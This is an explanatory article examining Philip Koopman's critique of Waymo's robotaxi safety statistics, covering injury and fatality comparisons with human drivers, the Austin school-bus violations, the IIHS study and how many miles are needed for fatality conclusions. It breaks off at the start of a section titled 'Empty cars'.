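# Philip Koopman on Waymo's safety statistics and comparisons with human drivers

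## What Waymo publishes and how Koopman judges safety

Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Every few months it publishes a comparison of its cars' crash record with that of human drivers in the same places, and it concludes that its cars are "already making roads safer" where they operate. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor of engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks the figures support much less than that. "No one has enough data to know anything about fatalities yet," he said in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, and he estimated that it would take a billion miles of driving. Waymo concedes that it has driven too little to test its rate of fatal crashes. They disagree about what Waymo may claim in the meantime, and about whether a lower crash rate, even if everyone accepted it, would be enough to show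 that the cars are safe.

Koopman has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, and for longer on embedded systems, the computers built into machines such as cars. He was the main technical contributor to UL 4600, a safety standard under which developers of autonomous products make a structured argument, supported by evidence, that their products are safe. His books include *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* and *Embodied AI Safety*. He has written that he hopes Waymo will eventually deliver the benefits it promises.

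### The safety data page

Waymo counts rider-only miles, which are miles its cars drive with no human driver, with or without a passenger. The name is a little misleading, because nearly half of the miles Waymo now drives in California carry no passenger, according to Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles by the end of June 2026, the cutoff for the September 2026 release. Of these, 92 million were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, and the rest in Austin and Atlanta. The comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, because Waymo has few freeway miles so far.

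The crashes come from reports that Waymo must file under the Standing General Order, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued in 2021. The order requires companies that run automated vehicles to report their crashes, including contacts that do only minor damage. Human drivers have no such duty, and many of their small collisions never reach the police. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports for *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, and judged that only 22% of the crashes were ones a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to the police. Comparing Waymo's raw total with a police total for human drivers would therefore be badly unfair to Waymo.

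For this reason the company concentrates on crashes with injuries or airbag deployments. It compares its crash rate with a human benchmark, which is the rate it estimates for human drivers from police and mileage records for the same areas. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who caused them and classes each by the worst injury to anyone involved, inside or outside its car. It reports the rate for each kind of crash in incidents per million miles.

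| Kind of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | Fewer crashes over 271.3 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 55 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 841 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 357 |

Serious-injury-or-worse crashes are those in which someone died or had a suspected serious injury. The 95% figure therefore includes deaths, but Waymo gives no separate rate for them. It does give separate figures for pedestrians (93% fewer injury crashes) and cyclists (86% fewer).

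Waymo attaches 95% confidence intervals to its rates. These are ranges produced by a method that captures the true rate in 95% of repeated samples, and their width depends mostly on the number of crashes. In the top row, a reduction of 94.8%, or 55 crashes, implies about 58 crashes at the human rate and 3 for Waymo. For 3 crashes, the exact Poisson method, which Waymo uses for its rates, gives a range of roughly 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, or 0.002 to 0.03 per million miles. (This arithmetic uses Waymo's rounded figures; neither Waymo nor Koopman presents it this way.) The top of that range is fourteen times the bottom, so Waymo's true rate is still poorly known. But even the top is far below the human rate of 0.21, and luck is a very poor explanation for a gap of that size. A confidence interval doesn't account for a bad comparison, however. If the human benchmark is too high, more miles will narrow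 the interval without correcting the error.

The percentages have held steady as Waymo has driven more miles. In its March 2026 release, covering 170 million miles, Waymo (2026) reported 92% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse and, as before, 82% fewer injury crashes of any kind.

Waymo says its comparison with human drivers is not meant to establish whether its cars are "safe enough". It makes that judgment before each software release, through an internal process and a document called a safety case. The test is the "absence of unreasonable risk", which Koopman thinks is also insufficient.

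### One constraint among several

Koopman starts from the common standard that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a human driver. Engineers call this positive risk balance, meaning that the automated vehicle does no more harm overall than comparable human-driven vehicles. In his 2026 essay *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman calls this "table stakes". He also warns that it is hard to measure, because a new robotaxi on good roads in mild weather is a poor match for a population of drivers that includes teenagers, drunk drivers and owners of 20-year-old cars. A software update may also change the balance, so earlier results may no longer apply.

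Even if the measurement problem were solved, autonomous cars could pass the test of positive risk balance by a wide margin and still few people would call them safe. Koopman illustrates this with a hypothetical in which every car in the United States becomes autonomous tomorrow and road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000. All 10,000 victims are children in marked school-zone crosswalks, each killed by a speeding car that had just run a red light. One possible headline is that 30,000 lives were saved. Another is that lawbreaking robotaxis killed 10,000 schoolchildren, and Koopman expects it to overshadow the first, "for good reason". He stresses that he does not expect anything like this to happen.

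In a less shocking example from the same essay, Koopman supposes that robotaxi passengers face no risk while the risk to pedestrians triples. The United States had 7,522 pedestrian deaths in 2022, so tripling them gives about 22,600, just over half of the present total for all road users. Total deaths would fall by nearly half, but everyone too poor to ride would be in much more danger than before. Koopman argues that any single score lets one group's safety outweigh another's, however the groups are weighted.

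He proposes to replace the score with a set of thresholds. A vehicle must meet all of them, and doing well on one cannot make up for falling short on another. The idea comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who called it "satisficing". The first threshold is positive risk balance. The car should also drive as defensively as a competent commercial driver, and it should not shift risk onto any identifiable group, such as pedestrians or children. It should obey the rules of the road unless a reasonable driver would have cause not to, and do nothing that would get a human driver's license revoked. It should be free of defects that would justify a recall, conform to the industry's safety standards, and not make the transport system as a whole more dangerous. A car that meets every threshold need not be perfect, and Koopman says a vehicle that has already matched human drivers on crash rates should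 not be held back until those rates improve further.

Waymo's own test, the absence of unreasonable risk, is on the list, but Koopman does not think it is enough by itself either. When regulators apply it in recalls, they look for specific faults that can be identified and fixed. Koopman imagines a city where every car drives exactly as well as an average 18-year-old. Regulators might find no defect to recall, but the roads would be less safe than they are now.

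Waymo counts harm per mile. For the item about the transport system, Koopman would rather count harm per head of population, because cheap robotaxis may lead people to travel more, or to switch from buses and trains that are safer than any car. Waymo replies that its cars cut serious crashes by more than 80%, so total driving would have to grow by more than 80% before crashes rose, which it considers unrealistic.

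At a crash rate 82% below the human one, a robotaxi has to drive about 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile it replaces before crashes increase, which is better for Waymo than its own answer. However, a trip that replaces a bus ride takes almost no human-driven miles off the road, so any crash on it is an extra one. If robotaxis were only 20% safer, the break-even point would be 1.25 miles, and empty miles alone could bring them to that point. For deaths, nobody yet knows whether the safety advantage is that large or that small. A commenter on Koopman's essay argued that new trips are worth something to the people who take them, and that society does not impose a 40 mph limit on interstate highways merely because it would save lives.

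### The school buses in Austin

Koopman's constraints became a practical issue in the fall of 2025, when reports from Atlanta and then Austin described Waymo cars driving past school buses that had stopped, with red lights flashing, to let children on or off. Texas law forbids this. Waymo changed its software in November and announced a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. The violations continued, and by mid-January 2026 the Austin school district had counted 24. The district asked Waymo to stop operating during school bus hours, but Waymo declined. The company told a local television station that its cars have "12x fewer crashes involving injuries to pedestrians" than human benchmarks.

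Nobody was hurt in these incidents, so Waymo's injury figures do not include them and cannot be used to tell whether the cars stop for buses. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman compares the company to a motorist who contests a ticket by arguing that he has done this dozens of times and not hit a child yet. Koopman's own criterion is that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in any given situation. If it cannot be, he says the company should keep it out of that situation, and he notes that school districts publish their bus stops and times.

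He also argues that human drivers do better. Austin had issued more than 7,000 tickets to drivers for passing buses, which he puts at around 1% of the area's drivers, whereas 24 violations by a local fleet of 200 Waymo cars comes to 12%. In a later post, *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he puts the gap at "perhaps 10x" and calls this a back-of-the-envelope figure. It probably overstates the human advantage, because a Waymo car works most of the day and covers roughly five times the distance of a private car. Per mile, the gap might be closer to double. That adjustment is not Koopman's, and encounters with stopped buses would be a better denominator than miles. His other comparison is stronger. About 98% of the people ticketed in Austin that semester did not get a second ticket, while Waymo's software, in effect a single driver for every car, kept committing violations after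 two attempted fixes. Koopman grants that nobody has worked out how to count license points against a driver with hundreds of cars.

The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one of the January incidents in detail, and its account doesn't fully support either side. On the morning of January 12, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on East Oltorf Street. The car sent a query to a remote assistant, a Waymo agent in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles, all driven by people, also passed the bus.

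In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had worked, and the matter is still open. Most of the violations came after the date on which Waymo said the repair was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo responded that it has received no school-bus citation since March, St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*.

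Koopman argues that if the cars once stopped properly for buses and a software change ended that, then the miles in the total driven on older software are little evidence of how safe the current cars are. He does not know whether that happened. The concern looks weaker for injuries in general than it did in January, because about 100 million of the 271 million miles are newer than the data in the March release and the 82% reduction has not changed. It still applies to rare situations, which barely affect an injury rate.

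### What a reader asked him

In a comment on the post about the federal investigation, a reader who supported the inquiry argued against Koopman's whole approach. The reader asked whether it wouldn't be worth accepting autonomous vehicles that are less safe in a few rare situations if they are much safer overall and the result is far fewer deaths and injuries. The reader added that most people commit ten or more moving violations a day.

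Koopman called this a central point of tension. He replied that it will be years before anyone knows how the net statistics turn out at scale, and he considers Waymo's claims overstated. Until then, he said, people will compare robotaxis with human drivers one incident at a time. He wrote that this is "what society will demand in practice" and did not defend it as the best policy on utilitarian grounds.

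This only partly answers the reader, because predicting what the public will tolerate doesn't show whether the public would be right. Koopman comes closer in a footnote to the "safe enough" essay, where he accepts that acceptance may begin with "potentially not-quite-as-many" lives saved, provided the other constraints are met, and that the loss rates can improve from there. Someone who counts only deaths will reject that, but in Austin, meeting the constraint required little of Waymo. The district had asked it only to keep its cars off the road while the school buses were out, not to leave the city or give up its lower injury rate.

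## The claim that Waymo is already saving lives

The main claim on Waymo's safety page is about injuries and airbag deployments. Others have gone further and claimed that robotaxis save lives. *The Economist* concluded that they "are almost certainly saving lives", and in December 2025 the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin wrote in *The New York Times* of a "public health imperative" to expand them. Zipper (2026) quotes and disputes both in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*. Koopman had already criticized the company itself in 2024, writing in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that Waymo was "disingenuously messaging that they are already saving lives" and calling such statements hype.

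His objection is based on how rare traffic deaths are. American drivers cover roughly 100 million miles for each death, so a fleet must drive a very long way before anyone can learn much from its record on deaths.

### How many miles would be enough

Koopman's answer has risen from 100 million miles to 2 billion. That looks like moving the goalposts, but the figures answer different questions.

Koopman's lowest figure comes from an October 2023 presentation in San Francisco, *Autonomous Vehicle Policy Issues*, where he said that "proof of saving lives requires 100+ million miles" (Koopman, 2023). This was a rough minimum, the distance over which human drivers would cause about one death. Each company had then driven about 5 million miles in the city, and he compared declaring victory so early to collecting a medal after the first mile or so of a marathon.

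Even 100 million miles without a death would be weak evidence that a fleet is safer than human drivers. If deaths occur at random and at the human rate of about one per 100 million miles, a fleet has a 37% chance (e⁻¹) of covering that distance without one. At 200 million miles the chance is 14%, and at 300 million it is 5% (e⁻³). Driving 300 million miles without a death would therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, a fatality rate above one per 100 million miles. In general, after N miles with no deaths, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate per mile is about 3 divided by N.

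This is the source of the 300 million miles in Koopman's 2024 post. That distance would show only that Waymo is no worse than the average American driver. The distance needed depends on the human death rate. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, a January 2026 reply to Zipper, uses 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, and at that rate about 240 million miles would be enough.

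Each death increases the mileage a fleet needs. Against a human rate of one death per 100 million miles, a fleet with one death needs about 474 million miles to pass the same test, a fleet with two needs 630 million, and a fleet with three needs 775 million. This is why Koopman said in 2024 that "the bar is set at perfection right now", and why he had advised cities a year earlier to expect no deaths at all for several years.

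Zipper reports the figure of 2 billion miles, which Koopman gave as the point where clear comparisons with human drivers become possible, but does not give its derivation. The same arithmetic shows what the extra distance would buy. Over 300 million miles human drivers would cause about three deaths, and Waymo would have to cause none. Over a billion, the figure Koopman gave The New Republic, they would cause ten, and Waymo could show an advantage with four or fewer. Over 2 billion they would cause 20, and 12 would be few enough. A fleet that is 40% safer than human drivers could plausibly pass at 2 billion miles, whereas at 300 million it would probably fail through bad luck. (These calculations are not Koopman's.)

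RAND's 2016 report *Driving to Safety* concluded, in a passage Zipper quotes, that proving autonomous vehicles safe by driving them could take anywhere from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles. The range is so wide because smaller differences take more miles to detect. By the method used above, showing a 20% reduction in deaths takes about 7 billion miles, and showing a 3% reduction takes about 300 billion. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier takes the RAND study as an argument for using other measures in addition to side-by-side comparisons.

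### The 20-year estimate

In the 2024 post, Koopman estimated how long Waymo would take to drive 300 million miles. Waymo was then giving 50,000 paid rides a week. At 5 miles a ride, that comes to 13 million miles a year, so 300 million miles would take 23 years. It would take 19 years at 6 miles a ride and 16.5 years at 7. He rounded these estimates to "about 20 years with ZERO fatalities".

Waymo took about two years to reach 300 million miles. It had driven 170.7 million rider-only miles by the end of 2025 and 271.3 million by the end of June 2026, or about 50 million a quarter. At that pace, it passed 300 million in late August 2026. Koopman had specified "at current deployment rates". He expected growth, but thought the question would stay open for many years even with reasonable growth.

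His calculation was also too pessimistic for 2024, because it left out the miles driven without passengers, which Waymo includes in its total. If those miles made up nearly half the total in 2024, as they now do in California, 50,000 rides a week meant close to 30 million miles a year, and the wait would have been about ten years.

Koopman also raises the problem of empty miles. He told Zipper he would expect robotaxis to do a third as much harm to their occupants as ordinary taxis, simply because they carry fewer people. A taxi always has a driver and has a passenger about half the time, so it averages 1.5 people, while a robotaxi that is empty half the time averages 0.5. Some of any reduction in deaths per mile would therefore come from carrying fewer people rather than from better driving.

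Waymo covered the distance, but not without a death. The first fatal crash involving one of its driverless cars came in January 2025.

### The fatal crashes

At least three fatal crashes have involved a Waymo car with nobody at the wheel. All three cars were empty, and everyone who died was outside them.

On a Sunday evening in January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco crashed into a line of vehicles waiting at a traffic light, killing a passenger in one of them and a dog. NBC Bay Area reporter Bigad Shaban called this the first US death in a crash involving a car with no one in the driver's seat. Waymo told the station that its car was standing still when another vehicle, which the speeding car had just hit, ran into it from behind.

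The Tempe, Arizona, crash followed in September 2025. According to Waymo's account to the federal regulator, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, the car was signaling right and slowing for a pedestrian crossing a parking lot entrance when a motorcycle hit its rear left corner. The rider fell into the road, where a passing car struck him and drove off. The report gives the Waymo's speed as 8 mph. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* noted at the time that Brad Templeton, a columnist who used to advise Waymo, had written that the company was "apparently not at fault".

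The Dallas crash in August 2026 is harder to classify. Alvarez (2026) reports in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* that a Waymo traveling at 24 mph began to slow when it detected a pedestrian stepping into the road on the far side, about 150 feet ahead. An SUV doing about 35 mph in a 30 mph zone hit the man and threw him about 30 feet, into the Waymo's lane. He struck the left rear side of the Waymo, which had slowed to about 5 mph, and later died in the hospital. The police said nobody was at fault.

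### Two deaths, four counts

Most of the argument over these crashes took place when Waymo had driven 127 million miles and two of the crashes had happened. People who agreed on the facts still reached very different totals.

Waymo's supporters often count only deaths that were the company's fault, which gives a total of zero. Matthew Raifman, a traffic safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, divided total miles by total deaths and told Zipper that the result was worse than the average for American drivers. The Argument compared Waymo's involvement in fatal crashes with that of human-driven cars and found Waymo slightly better. In *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, Koopman used pro-rata fatalities, which assign each vehicle in a crash an equal share of the deaths.

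| What is counted | Waymo's total | Miles per event, Waymo | Miles per event, human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths with Waymo at fault | 0 | none yet | no standard figure |
| Fatal crashes involving a Waymo | 2 | 64 million | 56 million |
| Whole deaths, Raifman's method | 2 | 64 million | 80 million |
| Pro-rata fatalities, Koopman's method | 0.47 | 270 million | 80 million |

Raifman's comparison is the weakest of the four. The human figure of 80 million miles per death is the total miles driven by all vehicles divided by the number of deaths, with each death counted once. Raifman counts a death in full against Waymo even when six other vehicles were in the crash. The Argument explains the error with two cars that each drive 100,000 miles and then collide, killing one person. Together the cars have driven 200,000 miles per death, but each has driven only 100,000 miles per fatal crash.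 If each death were counted in full against every fleet involved, the fleets' totals could add up to more deaths than occurred.

Koopman's method avoids this. The Tempe crash involved three vehicles, so Waymo's share is 0.33, and the San Francisco crash involved seven, so its share is 0.14. He acknowledges that the shares can seem unfair, since a robotaxi that caused a three-vehicle crash would also receive only 0.33. But he argues that no other method is consistent with dividing a whole fleet's deaths by its miles.

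He then compared 0.47 with a human figure of 0.63 to 0.7 and judged Waymo "roughly comparable to a human driver" so far, though he said there was far too little data to be confident. The comparison is unfair to Waymo because 0.63 is the probability that human drivers would have at least one fatal crash in 100 million miles, not the expected number of fatal crashes, which is 1 at the rate he assumes. Over 127 million miles, the expected number is 1.27, so by his own method, Waymo's rate is well under half the human rate. A reader made a similar point beneath the post.

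Two crashes are too few to show whether Waymo's cars are deadlier or safer than human drivers, however the deaths are divided into shares. For two deaths in 127 million miles, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 5.7 per 100 million miles. On The Argument's figures, human drivers are involved in fatal crashes at a rate of about 1.8 per 100 million miles. Waymo's true rate could be anywhere from about a ninth of that to three times as high.

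Dallas changes the totals but not the conclusion. If the SUV and the Waymo each take half of that death, Waymo's pro-rata count comes to about 0.97 over some 290 million miles. If there have been no others, three fatal crashes over that distance give an interval of roughly 0.2 to 3.0 per 100 million, which still includes the human rate. Should Waymo reach about 430 million miles without a fourth, it could rule out a rate as high as the human one on The Argument's figures. At the present pace that would be in the spring of 2027, much sooner than Koopman's 2 billion miles. (These figures are not Koopman's, and his post predates the Dallas crash.)

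Koopman's case against counting only at-fault deaths is stronger than his comparison with human drivers. He asks how to count a death when nobody is to blame, as the police later said of the death in Dallas, and who decides fault. In one crash, a robotaxi turned left in front of a speeding car and people in both vehicles were hurt. The company mostly blamed the other driver in its report. Koopman replies that being able to blame someone else "does not turn a stupid driving decision into a safe one". A company that reports only at-fault deaths also has less reason to teach its cars to avoid other people's mistakes. He would accept an at-fault measure alongside the full count if someone independent assigned the blame.

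The San Francisco crash shows a drawback of the full count, which assigns Waymo a seventh of a death for a car that was waiting at a red light. The comparison is still fair over enough miles, because human drivers also get hit at red lights and their figures include those deaths. But 127 million miles is few enough that one crash caused by someone else's speeding can change the result.

### Resetting the odometer

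All these calculations treat Waymo's miles as if a single driver had driven them, so Koopman's doubt about software changes, which he raised over the school buses, applies here too. He told Zipper that nobody can know whether bad software will turn a car into a "death machine" next Tuesday, and he suggested that companies "reset the odometer" on their incident data after each major update. Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's center for transportation technology, also questioned whether it makes sense to combine data from version 1.0 with data from version 3.0.

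Trent Victor, Waymo's director of safety research, replied that every major update goes through "rigorous testing and readiness review", with both real-world driving and simulation. In May 2026, Waymo filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) because its cars might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. The fault shows that release testing can miss problems, but it isn't evidence that an update made the cars worse.

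Applied strictly, Koopman's rule would make the question of deaths almost impossible to answer. Waymo listed its software as Version 10 in the Tempe report and as Version 11 in a July 2026 report. Its cars drove about 144 million miles between the end of September 2025 and the end of June 2026. If a new version number counts as a major update, each version may be replaced before it reaches 300 million miles, let alone 2 billion.

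A full reset also discards too much, since a new version presumably keeps most of what the old one did well. A general decline would soon be noticed. Over 50 million miles, there would be about 190 injury crashes at the human benchmark rate, against about 33 at Waymo's present rate, so a version as dangerous as human drivers would stand out within weeks. As with the school buses, a rare fault could stay hidden longer, in this case one that seldom causes a crash but is deadly when it does.

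### Whether to wait for the answer

Slotkin thinks the evidence is already good enough to act on. According to CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles* (2025), his article compares the results after roughly 100 million miles to those of a clinical trial that researchers stop early because the treatment plainly works and continuing would deny it to the control group.

The analogy is imperfect because researchers stop a trial on the outcome they measured, and Waymo has good measurements of injuries and airbag deployments rather than deaths. The Argument responds by pointing out that when an outcome is very rare, researchers normally study a more common one instead. It accepts that the deaths alone cannot show that Waymo is safer, but says the other results give "more than enough grounds to place our bets" on how the deaths will turn out. Waymo is more cautious. Victor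 told Zipper that there is "not yet sufficient mileage" for statistical conclusions about fatal crashes alone, and that more driving will make them possible.

Waymo has 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so Waymo's crashes would have to be more than five times as deadly, on average, for total deaths to match the human level. Liu suspects that robotaxi crashes may be deadlier, because passengers who trust the car may not wear seat belts. But that would affect only passengers, and the cars are often empty, so it seems unlikely to produce a fivefold difference.

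Waymo's 95% reduction in crashes causing serious injury or death is a poorer guide to deaths than it appears. Waymo's cars were in about three such crashes through June 2026. Its published rates imply that two were in San Francisco and one was in the Phoenix area, and two of the three were probably the fatal crashes in San Francisco and Tempe. By The Argument's figures, human-driven cars would have been in about five fatal crashes over the same distance. Two fatal crashes instead of five is encouraging, but it is a much smaller reduction than 95%, and chance could easily account for it. Neither Waymo nor Koopman makes this comparison.

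The number of lives at issue so far is also small. At 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about 3.4 deaths over Waymo's 271 million miles. Subtracting Koopman's figure of 0.47 deaths gives a best guess of about three lives saved, with a very wide margin of error. Slotkin's case therefore depends on what a much larger fleet would do.

Koopman replies to such arguments that nobody yet knows how that would turn out. "The jury is still out on Waymo fatality rates," he wrote in a blog post that Zipper quotes, and he expected it to be a long time before the answer was known. In his 2023 presentation he listed "future net risk improvement justifies taking chances" among the industry's overstated claims, and recommended a "do no harm" approach to deployment.

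Koopman doesn't ask companies to prove their fatality rate before they launch, which he considers impractical. In a January 2023 post on his blog, Safe Autonomy, he argued that developers should instead aim for a car at least ten times safer than a human driver, so that it is still acceptable if their estimate is badly wrong. The 82% reduction is a factor of 5.6, which is short of ten, and it applies to injuries rather than deaths.

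Slotkin wants the federal government to have Waymo's data independently verified and to require companies to report both their crash rates and their miles, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows*. In 2023, Koopman similarly told cities that they needed to be able to audit what the companies report about themselves.

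## The claim of far fewer injury crashes

Waymo has a much stronger case on injuries than on deaths, mainly because human-driven cars are in injury crashes roughly 200 times as often as in fatal ones. If Waymo's cars had 82% fewer of both, they would usually need about 2 million miles to show a lower rate of injury crashes, and more than 400 million to show a lower rate of fatal ones. (These two distances are neither Waymo's figures nor Koopman's.)

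Waymo explains the statistics with the example of an exam that 30% of students in a school district fail. If only one student in a class of 20 fails, the class has done significantly better than the district, even though it is small. For the same reason, it hardly matters that Waymo has driven only 271 million miles while Americans drive trillions a year. Chance cannot explain an 82% reduction over that distance, so the dispute is about the human crash rate used for comparison.

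### How Waymo estimates the human rate

Waymo's researchers start with state records of police-reported crashes and with mileage data for the counties where the company operates. They keep only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. They count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, which avoids the mismatch in Raifman's comparison of deaths. Nationally, police reports show 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles but only 1.9 crashes.

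The researchers then adjust the result for location and for unreported crashes. Dense districts have higher crash rates than quiet ones, so the researchers weight each part of a county by the miles Waymo drives there. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, and correcting for these raises the human injury rate by nearly half. Waymo concedes that a national estimate may not fit its cities. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the benchmark would be about 2.56 per million miles, and the reduction would be 74%. The airbag and serious-injury benchmarks have no such correction, so those comparisons probably understate Waymo's advantage slightly.

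The main published study to use this method covers 56.7 million rider-only miles and appeared in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. In it, Waymo reported 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than the human benchmark, 82% fewer with cyclists and with motorcyclists, and 96% fewer at intersections. Waymo also reported 85% fewer serious-injury-or-worse crashes, but based on very few cases. At the current benchmark, human drivers would have had about 12 such crashes over that distance, which implies Waymo had about two. A rough calculation from those counts gives a 95% confidence interval of a 40% to 98% reduction.

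An earlier 2023 paper on Waymo's first 7.1 million miles found 55% fewer police-reported crashes. Its results for crashes with any property damage were inconclusive because it is hard to estimate how many minor crashes human drivers have.

The reduction varies a lot by crash type. Over the miles Waymo drove to June 2026, human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. For rear-end crashes, which now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, the figures are 169 and 88.

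### An outside check

Until this summer, the obvious weakness of these studies was that Waymo's own staff had done them. Henry Liu told Zipper in January that he had not seen "any unbiased, transparent analysis" of autonomous vehicle safety. Timothy Lee of the newsletter Understanding AI told The Argument that outside researchers could use Waymo's public data to check its work, but that "no one else has picked up the baton."

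The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published its own comparison in July 2026, using a different method. Teoh and colleagues counted only the Waymo crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 that they judged serious enough to report to the police, rather than estimating how many crashes human drivers leave unreported. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways, had 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%), and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower (68% to 89%).

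The method relies on judgment, since the researchers set aside 308 of Waymo's 372 driverless crashes as too minor to report, leaving 64. But Waymo would have needed about 203 reportable crashes to match the human rate. For Waymo to have had that many, the researchers would have to have wrongly set aside about 139 of the 308, which seems very unlikely.

Their study can't confirm Waymo's claims about pedestrians and cyclists because it includes only one Waymo crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was slightly above the human rate, but the confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 3.7 times the human rate.

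In San Francisco, Waymo had 76% fewer injury crashes but only 35% fewer crashes of all kinds. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests the smaller figure may come from inconsistencies in what people report to the police. The study's figures fit that explanation. More than half of the human crashes on record in San Francisco involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix, so San Francisco's records probably miss many minor crashes.

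The table compares the two sources on injury crashes. It shows Waymo's rates for human drivers without the correction for unreported crashes, because the Institute does not correct for them.

| City | Human injury crashes per million miles, Institute | The same, Waymo (uncorrected) | Waymo's reduction, per Institute | Waymo's reduction, per Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.33 | 81% | 71% |
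| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 1.69 | 77% | 65% |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 4.56 | 76% | 90% |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.21 | 100% (no injury crashes) | 84% |
| All cities | 1.49 | 2.56 | 81% | 82% |

The two estimates of the human crash rate agree almost exactly in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's is more than three times the Institute's. This is probably because the Institute used the whole urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars do most of their driving. Waymo's approach is sensible for a taxi fleet, but it strongly affects the overall result. Using the Institute's rate for San Francisco lowers Waymo's 82% reduction to about 71%, or to 57% if the correction for unreported crashes is also removed.

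The airbag figure is much sturdier. Even if San Francisco's airbag benchmark were as low as that of Los Angeles, the lowest of the five cities, the reduction would be 79% instead of 82%. (Neither Waymo nor the Institute makes these calculations.)

Waymo welcomed the study and said it "confirms our previous peer-reviewed analyses". The Institute was less satisfied with the federal data, because companies don't have to report their miles and only Waymo publishes enough mileage for a comparison. The researchers also had to reduce 1,692 crash records to 977 separate incidents before they could start. David Harkey, the Institute's president, says in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". Teoh and colleagues want the government to require mileage reports by month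 and location.

Koopman does not appear to have commented on the study. The study agrees with him on one point, that a lower crash rate than humans does not by itself make a robotaxi "safe".

### New cars, average drivers and good roads

Koopman complains that a new robotaxi on good roads is a poor match for the general population of cars and drivers. This complaint applies to both the Institute's study and Waymo's, which correct for some of the differences he lists but not others.

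Neither corrects for the age of the cars. Newer cars often have automatic emergency braking, which prevents about half of rear-end crashes. According to Waymo, these make up about a quarter of all crashes, so putting the system in every human-driven car would prevent at most one crash in eight. Newer cars also protect their occupants better, which would reduce injuries further, but probably not by enough to account for most of an 82% gap. The reinsurer Swiss Re has compared Waymo directly with newer cars, using insurance claims.

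Neither study removes drunk, distracted or teenage drivers from the human average. Waymo includes them on purpose because it wants to know what its cars change about the roads as they are. Teoh and colleagues think it is legitimate to ask this, and also to ask how the cars compare with how well a human could drive. A city deciding whether to admit robotaxis has good reason to ask the first question, since some of the trips they replace would have had a drunk or tired driver. The second question is closer to Koopman's standard of a careful and competent driver, but nobody can answer it properly yet. Waymo says there are no good figures for how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so researchers cannot work out a crash rate for them. To match Waymo, sober, attentive drivers would need an injury rate less than a fifth of the human average.

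Koopman had earlier objected when Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, used young ride-hail drivers as its baseline. Streetsblog rejects human drivers as a baseline altogether because it considers the bar too low, and cites an estimate that drivers die at ten times the rate of transit riders.

Waymo's method corrects for roads more than for other factors, by using the same counties and giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive. Liu objected that Waymo has mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 mph or less, while people also use faster roads. The Argument replied that San Francisco's streets are more dangerous than the national average, so a comparison limited to city streets helps Waymo. Differences in speed limits remain, however. In the Institute's study, 48% of Waymo's crashes were on streets with limits of 25 mph or less, against 8% of human crashes, though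 the limit was unknown for about a quarter of the human ones. Crashes on slower streets should be milder, so this difference may make Waymo's injury figures look better, but nobody can tell by how much without mileage by speed limit.

Waymo has recently started driving on freeways, but its 82% figure excludes them. In the Institute's areas, human drivers had 22% of their police-reported crashes on freeways.

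Using the same counties also accounts for most differences in weather, but the results may not apply to cities with snow. Waymo does not yet adjust for time of day, which may make its results look worse. Crash rates are higher late at night, and 41% of Waymo's crashes in the Institute's study happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes.

### Empty cars

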